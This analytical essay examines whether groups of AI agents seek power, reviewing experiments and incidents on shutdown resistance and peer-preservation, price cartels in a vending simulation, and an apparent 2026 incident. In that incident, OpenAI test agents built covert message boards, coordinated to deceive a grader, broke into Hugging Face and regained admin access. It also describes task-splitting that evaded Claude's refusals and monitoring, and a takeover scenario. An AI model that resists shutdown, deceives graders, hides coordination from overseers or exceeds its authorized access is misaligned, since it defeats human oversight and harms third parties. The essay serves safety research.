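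The first test suggests that the agents sought control as a means of completing the assigned task. In one run, an agent running Mythos Preview considered taking away the others' access because the alternative might be "an infinite deploy war". This is the ordinary single-agent argument for seeking power, prompted here by conflict with rivals. The second test shows that the behavior depends heavily on the model, since newer models mostly made peace. For the third test, Anthropic doesn't report a run in which the three agents had compatible orders.

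Anthropic reports no single-agent comparison for this experiment either. A suitable comparison would give an agent the same order on a server where an ordinary maintenance script keeps restoring the old program. If the agent disabled the script and hid its own work, it would show the same fault without contact with other agents. If it asked for help instead, the other agents probably caused the behavior in the original experiment.

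Another of Anthropic's experiments comes nearer to the strict version. Several agents had to get jobs through a system that could handle only a limited number. With no way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs done, but together they overwhelmed the system. The group didn't acquire resources, though, because it ended up with almost nothing more to work with.

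### Competing companies in Vending-Bench Arena

Vending-Bench, a simulation from the AI testing company Andon Labs, involves money directly. In the single-agent version, one agent runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model's score as the average of five runs. In the Arena version, several agents each run a machine at the same location and compete for customers.

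Agents repeatedly made price agreements. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena. In a later run with three models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 finished that run with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented bids from suppliers during the run, but cautions that a simulation doesn't prove it would do the same in a real business.

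In one plan that went beyond prices, quoted in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 described supplying a competitor with goods and "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". This strategy fits Pfeffer and Salancik's account of how organizations gain power over others that depend on them for resources. Controlling a competitor's supplies would be useful under many business metrics, so this is a fairly good example of a convergent means.

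The Arena is still weak evidence about organizations of narrow agents, because each company in it has one agent that plans everything. The single-agent argument already covers that case. The agents were also told to make as much money as possible, so their profits alone aren't evidence of instrumental convergence. The Arena adds rivals to the single-agent version, so comparing the two shows how competition affects an agent, but not how dividing a company's work among several agents would.

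On the first test, Fable 5 sought control as a means to profit. Results on the second test again differ between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found fewer cartels than with earlier models and no sign of their deceptive or power-seeking tactics, although Opus 4.8 earned less. Some of those tactics returned with Fable 5, so newer models don't steadily improve in this respect. For the third test, Andon Labs could set a profit target and give full marks to every company that reaches it. If an agent still tried to control its competitor's supplies after reaching the target, that would be much stronger evidence of a drive for power.

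Sellers may not need to conspire to fix prices. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, three to eight sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices exactly by watching a public list. A ban on private messages would therefore not be enough to restore competition.

### Testing for resources and growth

None of these experiments compares how many resources a team and a matched single agent acquire, or how far each expands.

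| Experiment | Main outcome | Comparison with a single agent | What the group could acquire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Business and ethics scores | Same model and task | Nothing beyond its assigned tools |
| Strange Loop Canon | Accuracy of company records | Same scenario and seeds | Very little |
| DeepMind's 100 agents | Solved conjectures and cheating | None in the press accounts | Credit for a fixed set of problems |
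| Anthropic's shared codebase | How the conflict ended | None reported | Control of one server |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Money | A version without rival agents | Money, as instructed |

*Human Values Matter* (2026) defines power-seeking in a way that would suit such a comparison. It studies simulated communities of agents that compete for food and factories, and counts an action as power-seeking if the agent seeks control or resources beyond what it needs for short-term survival. An agent that attacks others when it already has enough would qualify, while one that attacks to avoid starvation counts as preserving itself. But this method classifies the purpose of each agent's action, so it could miss a company that acquired far too much through a series of modest requests. Under the strict version, in which no single agent seeks power, those would be the only cases to find.

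Matching the conditions is difficult. Anthropic compared 45 agents cooperating to find security flaws in software with agents searching separately. The cooperating group found 266 flaws, and the separate agents found 21. But the group processed about four times as much text, and roughly half of its finds came from parts of the software that the separate agents had not been told to search. Within the same parts, the two methods found about the same number of flaws for the amount of text processed. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the group had expanded its own task, but its instructions were broader from the start.

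A fair test could give the same backlog of repairs to a single agent and to an organization of three, with the same model, deadline and permission to order servers. A third arrangement, in which three agents each handle a third of the backlog and never communicate, would separate the effect of organization from the effect of having more agents. The researchers would count how many servers each arrangement ordered and how many it still held a week after finishing.

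The organization might order too many servers because each agent adds a safety margin to the request it passes on. Suppose the work needs 100 servers and each agent adds 20%. The repair agent asks for 120, the buying agent raises this to 144, and the orchestrator orders about 173. A single agent with the same habit would order 120. No agent wanted a surplus of 73 servers, and each could defend its own decision.

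The researchers could test whether such a surplus is only accumulated caution by telling the agents that servers beyond 100 won't improve the result. They would also need to run several rounds, with each budget depending on the previous round's score, because an organization that orders too much in a single round isn't rewarded for it.

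## Experiments on shutdown where several agents are involved

Shen and colleagues' AI organizations stopped by themselves once they had delivered a proposal or a program, so nobody had to switch them off. Other researchers have tested how AI agents respond to attempts to shut them down. Most of these tests involve a single agent, but they also matter for groups, because some agents may ignore a stop order whether or not they work with other agents.

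### Single agents with unfinished work

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, gave thirteen models a list of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would start a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, according to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

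Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the researchers had assigned a task and given no sign that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task lowered the rate to 67%. The rate dropped to 2% only when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction.

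In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind tried other clarifications on three leading models. The models stopped resisting when told that the way to shut down was to ask for the next problem. They also stopped when told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, although a model that wanted to survive should have resisted harder after hearing that. Eagerness to finish the task, or confusion about which instruction took priority, explains these results better than a wish to survive.

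### ShutdownMod

The broadest test of single agents is *ShutdownMod*, published in October 2026. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) cut off each recording of an agent doing software work at ten different points and inserted a message calling for a stop. The model under test could then stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature that showed whether the message came from its authorized operator. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two standard benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 sessions with real developers from the SWE-chat collection. With seven models and six wordings of the message, this made 63,000 tests.

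The models failed to stop about 1,200 times altogether. The failure rate was 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% for the developer sessions and 3.6% for Terminal-Bench 2. Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check, and some in which they hid a fake stop order in a file the agent had to read. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without it | Stopped by a fake order |
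|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The spare-parts company's maintenance agent faced the same choice between obeying any stop order and ignoring some real ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake orders. It also ignored almost a quarter of the real ones when it had no signature check, but obeyed every real order in this set when it had one. An owner can therefore remove much of the problem by giving agents a way to verify who sent an order.

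Roughly 300 of the 1,200 failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it genuine. In one of them, Kimi K3 postponed stopping because it had finished its repair but not yet submitted it. Some of the failures look harmless, though. In nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop and then picked the option to postpone.

The models' explanations were mostly about the work. Depending on the set of tasks, the models said that the task had priority in 12% to 26% of the failures, and said they suspected the order was fake in 8% to 39%. Biyani and colleagues don't list survival as a separate reason, but they group the rarer reasons as "other", and the models gave no reason for about half of the failures on SWE-bench Verified. Biyani and colleagues also caution that a stated reason may not be the real one.

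Failures also varied with the wording of the message. The version that produced the fewest failures in all three sets contained no order to stop. It only said that the requesting team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes. On SWE-chat, a plain "Stop now, please" produced the most failures. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, because a model that keeps running in order to finish its task has no reason to continue once the task is cancelled. The comparison also resembles the third of the three tests, which checks whether a pattern changes when the metric does. But the messages differed in other ways, and on SWE-chat an emergency halt from a human overseer worked almost as well as the cancellation.

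These tests begin when the stop order arrives. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model would therefore get a perfect score if it talked its operator out of ever sending one. They also blocked the commands the models proposed after the order, so the tests show what a model tried to do next but not whether anyone could have stopped it.

### Models that protected other models

In spring 2026, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses reported in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Crispino, Siu and colleagues, 2026) that models will also act to keep another model running. According to Kahn (2026), in *研究发现:人工智能模型会暗中密谋,保护同伴不被关闭*, a report in Fortune's Chinese edition, the researchers gave the model under test a job at a fictional AI company called OpenBrain. The model had to grade another model's work or manage the server files that held the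 other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If it did the job honestly, the other model would be shut down.

The seven models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All of them protected the other model in some runs, although DIGIT reports that nobody had told them to or given them an incentive. The 99% rate DIGIT reports is the highest in the study, not an average.

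Potter and colleagues, quoted in Fortune (2026), suggested a general reluctance to harm other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Others were more skeptical. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) raises the possibility that the models were imitating the human social behavior that fills their training data. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute told Wired that the models were "just doing weird things" that people should try to understand better.

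Whether an agent's reluctance to report another's faults comes from solidarity or imitation makes little difference to an owner who relies on those reports. The distinction matters more for predicting when the reluctance will appear. A model that imitates stories about loyal colleagues should respond strongly to how the researchers describe the situation, while a model with a settled aim of keeping other models running should pursue that aim under most descriptions.

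### A partner's shutdown with no task to finish

A study from the universities of Stuttgart and Oxford, which the German press reported in autumn 2026, tested 17 models on several variations of the story. Agents interfered with the shutdown of another agent in 38.3% of the runs, compared with 8.4% of the control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026), which relays a report by the technology site Golem. The headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's interview with the Stuttgart researcher Thilo Hagendorff, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), is about agents sabotaging their own shutdown and talking of murder, but the 38.3% refers to the shutdown of a partner.

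The agents were told only to explore their surroundings, so they had no work that a shutdown could interrupt. The researchers chose this setup to rule out the explanation that fits the math problems, which is that an agent resists shutdown to finish its task. The changes they then made had quite different effects.

| Change to the situation | Effect on interference, as etailment reports it |
|---|---|
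| More agents | More frequent |
| Shutdown seems more final | More frequent |
| Explicit ban on interfering | Less frequent, but still present |
| Unfamiliar agent instead of a partner | Less frequent |
| Shutdown presented as routine | Much less frequent |
| Unrelated task to work on | Almost none |
| Task that itself triggers the shutdown | More frequent again |

The result for unrelated work is the most surprising, because unfinished work seems to cause resistance in single agents, so the two kinds of resistance probably have different causes. In the math test, the shutdown would have kept the model from reaching its assigned result, but in the Stuttgart and Oxford study, keeping the partner running didn't help with anything the researchers had asked for. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can interfere with a shutdown, but weak evidence of instrumental convergence.

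It also makes the 38.3% figure a poor guide to ordinary companies, where agents nearly always have work to do. In the spare-parts company, the sales agent would probably ignore a colleague's shutdown. The staffing agent might take notice if the owners had told it to halve the number of agents, because the shutdown would then be its task.

Caution about irreversible actions could explain part of the behavior. Developers have good reasons to train models not to destroy what can't be restored, and the agents interfered more often when the shutdown seemed final. The researchers could check this by asking the agents to delete something equally valuable that isn't an agent, such as the only copy of a customer database. Caution alone wouldn't explain why the agents protected a partner more than a stranger.

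The effect of group size is also ambiguous. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of interfering, whatever the others do. At least one will interfere in 19% of runs with two agents and in 41% of runs with five, even though no agent influences another. A group effect would raise the rate per agent, so the rate per agent would be more informative than the rate per run.

### Attachment or imitation

If agents protect their partners out of attachment, replacing the agents with fresh copies that have never met would remove the motive. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) suggests that the motive may be something else. In that study, language-model agents decided whom to give points to. Merely telling them that they belonged to a group had a large effect only when they lost nothing by giving. Once they could keep the points for themselves, most of the remaining favoritism came from the group's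 history. Agents favored whichever group they had seen their own group favor.

Sharing points is very different from preventing a shutdown, but the finding suggests two changes to the Stuttgart and Oxford experiment. Researchers could penalize an agent for protecting another, for example by reducing the protector's running time, and they could show the agents a record in which earlier partners had let each other be switched off. If either change ended the interference, owners would have an easy remedy and a reason to keep records of successful resistance out of the shared memory.

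Emergence World, a company's own simulation, gives little support for a general drive to survive. Euronews (2026) reported that its agents had to earn energy and died if they ran out or if a council meeting voted for their death. In the world run by GPT-5 Mini, the agents committed only two crimes but failed to do what they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. The Grok 4.1 agents committed 183 crimes in four days and then died out too. Nobody ordered these agents to stop, so the simulation did not test corrigibility.

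### Continued operation that no agent chose

Both peer-protection studies fit the weak version of the claim about AI organizations. In each, the group gives an agent the opportunity to protect its partner, but the disposition to do so is the agent's own. The agent decides that its partner should keep running and acts on that decision, so an inspector who read its reasoning would have a good chance of identifying it as the agent responsible.

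To support the strict version, an experiment would have to show a shutdown failing even though no agent wanted to keep itself or another agent running. Machines can keep themselves running without such an aim. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?* recounts the psychologist Peter J. Marshall's example of a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low. Nobody worries about this, because the designers built in the recharging. The owners of an AI organization may have built in each part and still not know what the parts do together.

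An experiment on this would have to measure the organization's shutdown separately from that of its agents. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests one way to do this by proposing a legal entity for AI agents, an "A-corp", that holds the property, bears the reputation and faces the sanctions. The law would determine whether an A-corp still exists, so researchers could test whether agents try to prevent its closure, separately from whether they resist their own. Legal existence is the wrong measure for the strict version, though, because the problem would remain if a court dissolved the spare-parts company but its servers went on shipping parts.

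A better measure would be whether work continues. Researchers could build a company of ten agents, one of which restores whatever stops, and send every agent a signed stop order. They would record how each agent responded and check an hour later whether parts were still leaving the warehouse. The strict version would gain support if, under several metrics, the company kept running even though every agent obeyed every order that reached it. If the company kept running because one agent ignored its order, the cause would be the same fault that ShutdownMod measures.

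That fault is more serious in a group. If ten agents each fail to stop 3.6% of the time, the average rate on Terminal-Bench 2, and their failures are independent, at least one will carry on 31% of the time. This hardly matters if the remaining agent handles sales, but a maintenance agent could restore the other nine. Agrawal and colleagues also showed with a game-theoretic model that agents that would each accept shutdown alone may not accept it together.

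### Thorstad's objection and the best reply

Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from such experiments. He accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations and that some future ones probably will, unless developers intervene. But he disputes the further claim that future systems will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent.

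He gives four reasons for doubting that Schlatter and colleagues' results support that step. The models were solving math problems and couldn't have done significant harm. It was one study of one task. The persistent resistance came largely from Grok 4, a model that already had a poor reputation for safety. And the DeepMind follow-up shows that clearer instructions can eliminate the resistance.

ShutdownMod answers the second and third of these objections fairly well. It covers 150 tasks and sessions, and the highest failure rates came from Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, while Grok's newer version was among the most obedient when it could check signatures. It partly answers the fourth, since some models carried on after verifying a clear order. Qwen failed to stop in 18.2% of the SWE-chat tests with the bluntest wording. Thorstad also recommends giving reasons for a shutdown, but the evidence for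 that is mixed. There were few failures when the reason was that the task had been cancelled, but on SWE-chat, citing a production emergency led to nearly as many failures as giving no reason.

His first objection stands. As far as anyone can tell, no model in these experiments believed that continuing would cause a disaster, and most models with a signature check stopped more than 98% of the time. The results support the modest claim that low rates of resistance persist across models and tasks. It would take a further argument to show that resisting shutdown to finish a coding task could lead to the end of humanity.

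Thorstad also gives a reason to expect AI systems to obey when it matters most. He compares them to his dog, which drops the disgusting thing it has found on a walk when he asks, even though it would rather eat it. People rarely make urgent requests to stop without cause, so a system that receives one should conclude that continuing may be dangerous, if it cares about human preferences at all.

For AI organizations, the best reply to Thorstad is that his reasoning requires an agent that receives the shutdown request and can see what it refers to. An agent that books couriers may get the order in the middle of a harmless booking, without knowing what the whole company is doing. The maintenance agent may get no order and learn only that a worker is down. Evidence from dull, harmless tasks is then more relevant than Thorstad allows, because each agent's part in a disaster could look just as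 dull. But this reply shows only that his reassurance may not extend to narrow agents, not how often a company of them would fail to stop.

Thorstad also warns that the drawbacks of a remedy can outweigh its benefits. Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Thorstad illustrates the result with a small game in which an agent can collect more coins by pressing a button that extends play from two moves to five. An ordinary agent usually learns to press it, while one with the new training picks at random between the two lengths, however many coins the longer game offers. An AI organization that used this training could lose a lot of performance and still not be protected against agents undoing a shutdown, because a maintenance agent that didn't care how long it ran itself could still restore every other worker the owners had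 stopped.

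## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and similar incidents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. Nobody had made them a team, but they found each other, divided up the work and continued for days. About 1,200 agents used the message board behind the attack, compared with 100 agents in DeepMind's cheating experiment.

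OpenAI's own report and a second detailed account both appeared on August 26. The second, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

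### How isolated agents found each other

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specific flaw and submit a hidden code as proof. In some tasks the flaw doesn't allow a break-in, which the test's developers hadn't intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. On these figures, each of the 198 was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

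Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. Many searched a shared service that supplied software packages, noticed traces of other agents there, and found that they could leave text. On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

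Agents had built such a board before. In May, during training, one agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in the same service asking others to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. On June 27, staff investigating a security alert saw agents using the service as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity crashed the service on July 4, and OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages. Tests resumed on July 7, and agents had a new board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on, and OpenAI concedes that some could have led to an earlier response.

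Within hours, the agents on the new board had worked out how to produce the code for any task. But they believed that an automated grader would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained the wrong way, so they set out to deceive the grader. They were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold information about how the grader worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents would have passed if they had just handed in their codes.

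### Leaders, assignments and vetoes

Ten hours after the board opened, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder gave it a file of notes, and it became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. It told some agents to look for ways to replace the programs they had to attack, and others to falsify the records of their work or interfere with the grader. Many recipients passed on parts of their assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that began with this coordinator.

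The agents also developed rules for sharing. A file could have an owner, and other agents could ask for a pause or veto a plan. When one owner disappeared along with an important file, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then put up its own copy. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead. After one agent impersonated another by accident, 19 agents began signing their messages so that others could check who had sent them.

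In the board's first hours, agents mostly helped each other with particular tasks. As the board grew, the messages became more general, and by July 10 most were about ways of deceiving the grader that would help all the agents. This change and the sharing of passwords and tools fit the argument about general subgoals in *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*. But these agents' goals were much less varied than the argument assumes, since all of them wanted a passing score on the same test.

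Each agent had its own task and score, and nobody had assigned them a common result to produce, so strictly speaking they weren't an AI organization. They developed a common aim because they all thought they had to get past the same grader.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

An agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could never watch the grader run. One agent realized that it could leave behind a script that would report to the board after the agent stopped. The script couldn't help that agent even if it worked, and a faulty script could make the agent fail its task. Other experiments could crash an agent or destroy the program it had to attack.

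The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run these experiments. When one volunteer tried to delay, another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds. The volunteer apparently went ahead. A different volunteer announced an experiment and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it.

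Many volunteers had already seen their code and believed that the grader would fail them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. Suppose such an agent gives itself a 5% chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up 0.05 expected passes and the group gains 3. An agent that cared only about its own score would still refuse. Wijk and colleagues noticed hardly any agents that took from the board without contributing, and many that wanted to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, which may explain part of this.

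The board illustrates why Bostrom suggested tracking the goals that persist among software agents rather than the agents themselves. The founder passed on its notes as its budget was running out, and the project continued under an agent new to the problem.

### How the attack ended

On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and within hours hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to join in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at that time took part, and the total number of participants reached about 700. OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

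At about 1:30 a.m. on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once. The attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Activity fell sharply, partly because there were fewer agents and partly because the attack had produced nothing useful about the grader. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some decided to wait for access to return, and one told the board that its line of work was dead.

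This is poor evidence of resistance to shutdown. Neither account describes an agent trying to prevent the end of its own run, but agents stopped without warning have no chance to resist. The agents in these accounts did work around automated security checks that blocked their next step.

The activity was harder to stop than the individual agents. The board reappeared two days after OpenAI erased it. On July 19, in a separate test, agents running a different internal model found keys and code left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. This renewed access, together with other agents' actions that day, gave agents access to much more of OpenAI's own infrastructure. In response, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. By July 25, the company had stopped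 all training and use of the main model involved.

The leftover keys are the part of the incident closest to the strict version. They let the activity resume with another model, though nobody has shown that the first agents left them for successors. But the new agents still had to choose to use them.

The board's membership grew largely because OpenAI launched more batches of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of the new agents found the board. The agents themselves expanded their access, first to the internet, then to another customer's rented computer, to Hugging Face and to OpenAI's systems. This expansion of access counts as resource acquisition in the sense relevant to instrumental convergence, because nobody had authorized it and the tasks didn't need it.

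### Applying the three tests

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning when they joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
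| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

On the first test, about two thirds of these agents sought resources useful for many purposes, though they wanted them in order to pass. None of their reasons was survival, and the volunteers gave up their own runs. The agents also knew that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

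Ethical doubts rarely changed what OpenAI's agents did. One agent refused to take part in the attack, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulation. Wijk and colleagues found that only three to six agents considered alerting a person, and none did so. In the DeepMind experiment, by contrast, about a quarter of the agents opposed the cheating. The difference may be that most of the OpenAI agents on the board found it while already looking for a way to cheat.

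An inspector who read these agents' reasoning wouldn't have cleared them, so the case fits the weak version much better than the strict one. It is also partly an ordinary single-agent problem. During training, an agent that only had to change the time shown on a social media post gave itself full control of its machine. Contact with the group seems to have taken the agents further, because they copied each other's methods and cited each other as a reason to continue. Running the same impossible tasks without a shared channel would show how much further the contact took them, but neither report includes such a run.

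The second test is whether the pattern continues with new agents. It did, even after OpenAI had emptied the board. But OpenAI had trained the main model during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board, and found that training had rewarded the use of improvised channels. Over one training run, the rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant while the more serious kinds increased sharply. So the new agents may have started with a habit formed partly by their predecessors' successes. This is an example of premise 1 of the group argument, with training instead of the owners keeping whatever raises the metric. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol instead of the main model, so the behavior wasn't limited to one model, though OpenAI developed both.

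Nobody changed the metric, so there is no proper third test. The evidence suggests that the agents treated Hugging Face as a means to an end. The coordinator seemed to give the attack less priority after its helpers found no connection to the programs they had to break into. It is less clear why agents obtained administrator rights to the package service on July 13, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell whether they used them. OpenAI could run a better test by giving full marks for correctly reporting that a task is impossible. If agents with impossible tasks still collected credentials after reporting this, trying to pass would no longer explain it.

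### What the investigators could see

OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. Their scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and anything after July 13, including the renewed break-in on July 19. They couldn't run the main model themselves. They estimate that the records they received cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

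There was too much text for three people to read, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. They also had no time to check the classification of motives carefully, so the figure of 66 out of 100 is only a rough guide. Anderson recommends always monitoring a group of agents with a model that none of them run on, ideally one from another family. The same advice would apply to choosing a model for an investigation.

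The models were also working under reduced safeguards during the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests to measure everything the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary tests after the incident, the product setup made models more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure.

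The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often OpenAI's products would do this, but better evidence about research systems, where companies run their most capable models with fewer safeguards. Even if each agent were a hundred times less likely to do this, group attacks might not become a hundred times rarer, because a single agent found both the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, and hundreds followed. A much smaller group might never have found either, though.

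### Other incidents in which agents combined their work

Copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 have also improvised ways to cooperate. On August 4, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tests of the model. According to Anderson, copies of it used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and used accounts that other agents had created. One copy also pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson considers the coordination less serious than in the Hugging Face case. It is still evidence against attributing all such cooperation to one company's training, unless Anthropic trains its models to cooperate in much the same way, which Anderson thinks likely.

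In an earlier case, agents with narrow tasks contributed to a harmful result without seeing the whole operation. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used its Claude models for espionage. The hackers had Claude break the campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then gave these to other copies of Claude. Dividing the work this way got around both the models' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. The case supports premise 3 but not the group argument's conclusion, because human hackers supplied the plan.

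### Do groups of agents become more ambitious?

Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, expects groups of this kind to develop more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. He gives three reasons, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

Ambitious goals need more resources, so an agent that has one is more likely to get stuck alone and look for partners. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents have ambitious goals and 90% of them get stuck, while 10% of the other 900 do. Then 90 ambitious agents and 90 modest ones look for partners, so ambitious agents are half of those looking, though they are a tenth of the population. If broken tasks raise the failure rate of the modest agents to 30%, the ambitious share falls to a quarter. The Hugging Face case was of this second kind, since the agents sought help because their tasks were impossible, not because their goals were too ambitious.

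This reasoning shows only that a group may be more ambitious than its average agent. Anderson claims that the group will be more ambitious than its own members, which requires the agents' goals to drift. If agents occasionally acquire new goals, the ambitious ones give them more reason to influence others and may therefore spread further. He calls this more speculative and admits that the agents kept to the modest goal of passing their tests. The investigators' findings, which he didn't have when he wrote, support that admission. The board's projects grew from a request for help with one task to an attack on a company, but the agents' purpose in pursuing them hardly changed. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will seek larger means to the same goal, even without drift.

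Anderson fears a selection effect, in which removing groups of agents leaves the most persistent and best hidden ones. His example is that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it and agents later built another. But according to OpenAI's report, some of its staff had seen the first board in June. The second board was also no better hidden, and agents seem to have built it because they had similar tasks and training to the earlier ones. The sudden end of many runs on July 12 had the opposite effect from the one he describes, since it removed the leading coordinators and the remaining agents did much less. Selection would work as Anderson fears only if something carried over from the surviving groups, such as leftover keys, habits reinforced in training or accounts of the incident in later training data.

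Cotra, writing in her own name, is much more alarmed. Six months before the incident, the publicly known cheating involved single agents editing tests or looking up answers. She feels the incident goes more than half of the way from that to AI systems taking over. She thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could disable the systems meant to find it and draw in newer models. It might then gain control of the company as staff hand over more of their work, and eventually of governments and armies that depend on the company's systems.

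Cotra's estimate is a personal impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. The renewed break-in on July 19 resembles one of her steps, because a different model used access that earlier agents had gained, but there is no sign that anyone planned it. The agents tried to fool a grader and, as Cotra acknowledges, made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have. Their goal also ended with the test, whereas the kind of hidden operation she describes seems to require agents whose goals outlast it.

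It might not need them if the company keeps giving new agents a motive. From May to July, OpenAI kept launching agents with tasks they couldn't complete, so each new batch had its own reason to look for a shared channel and use whatever the previous batch had left there.
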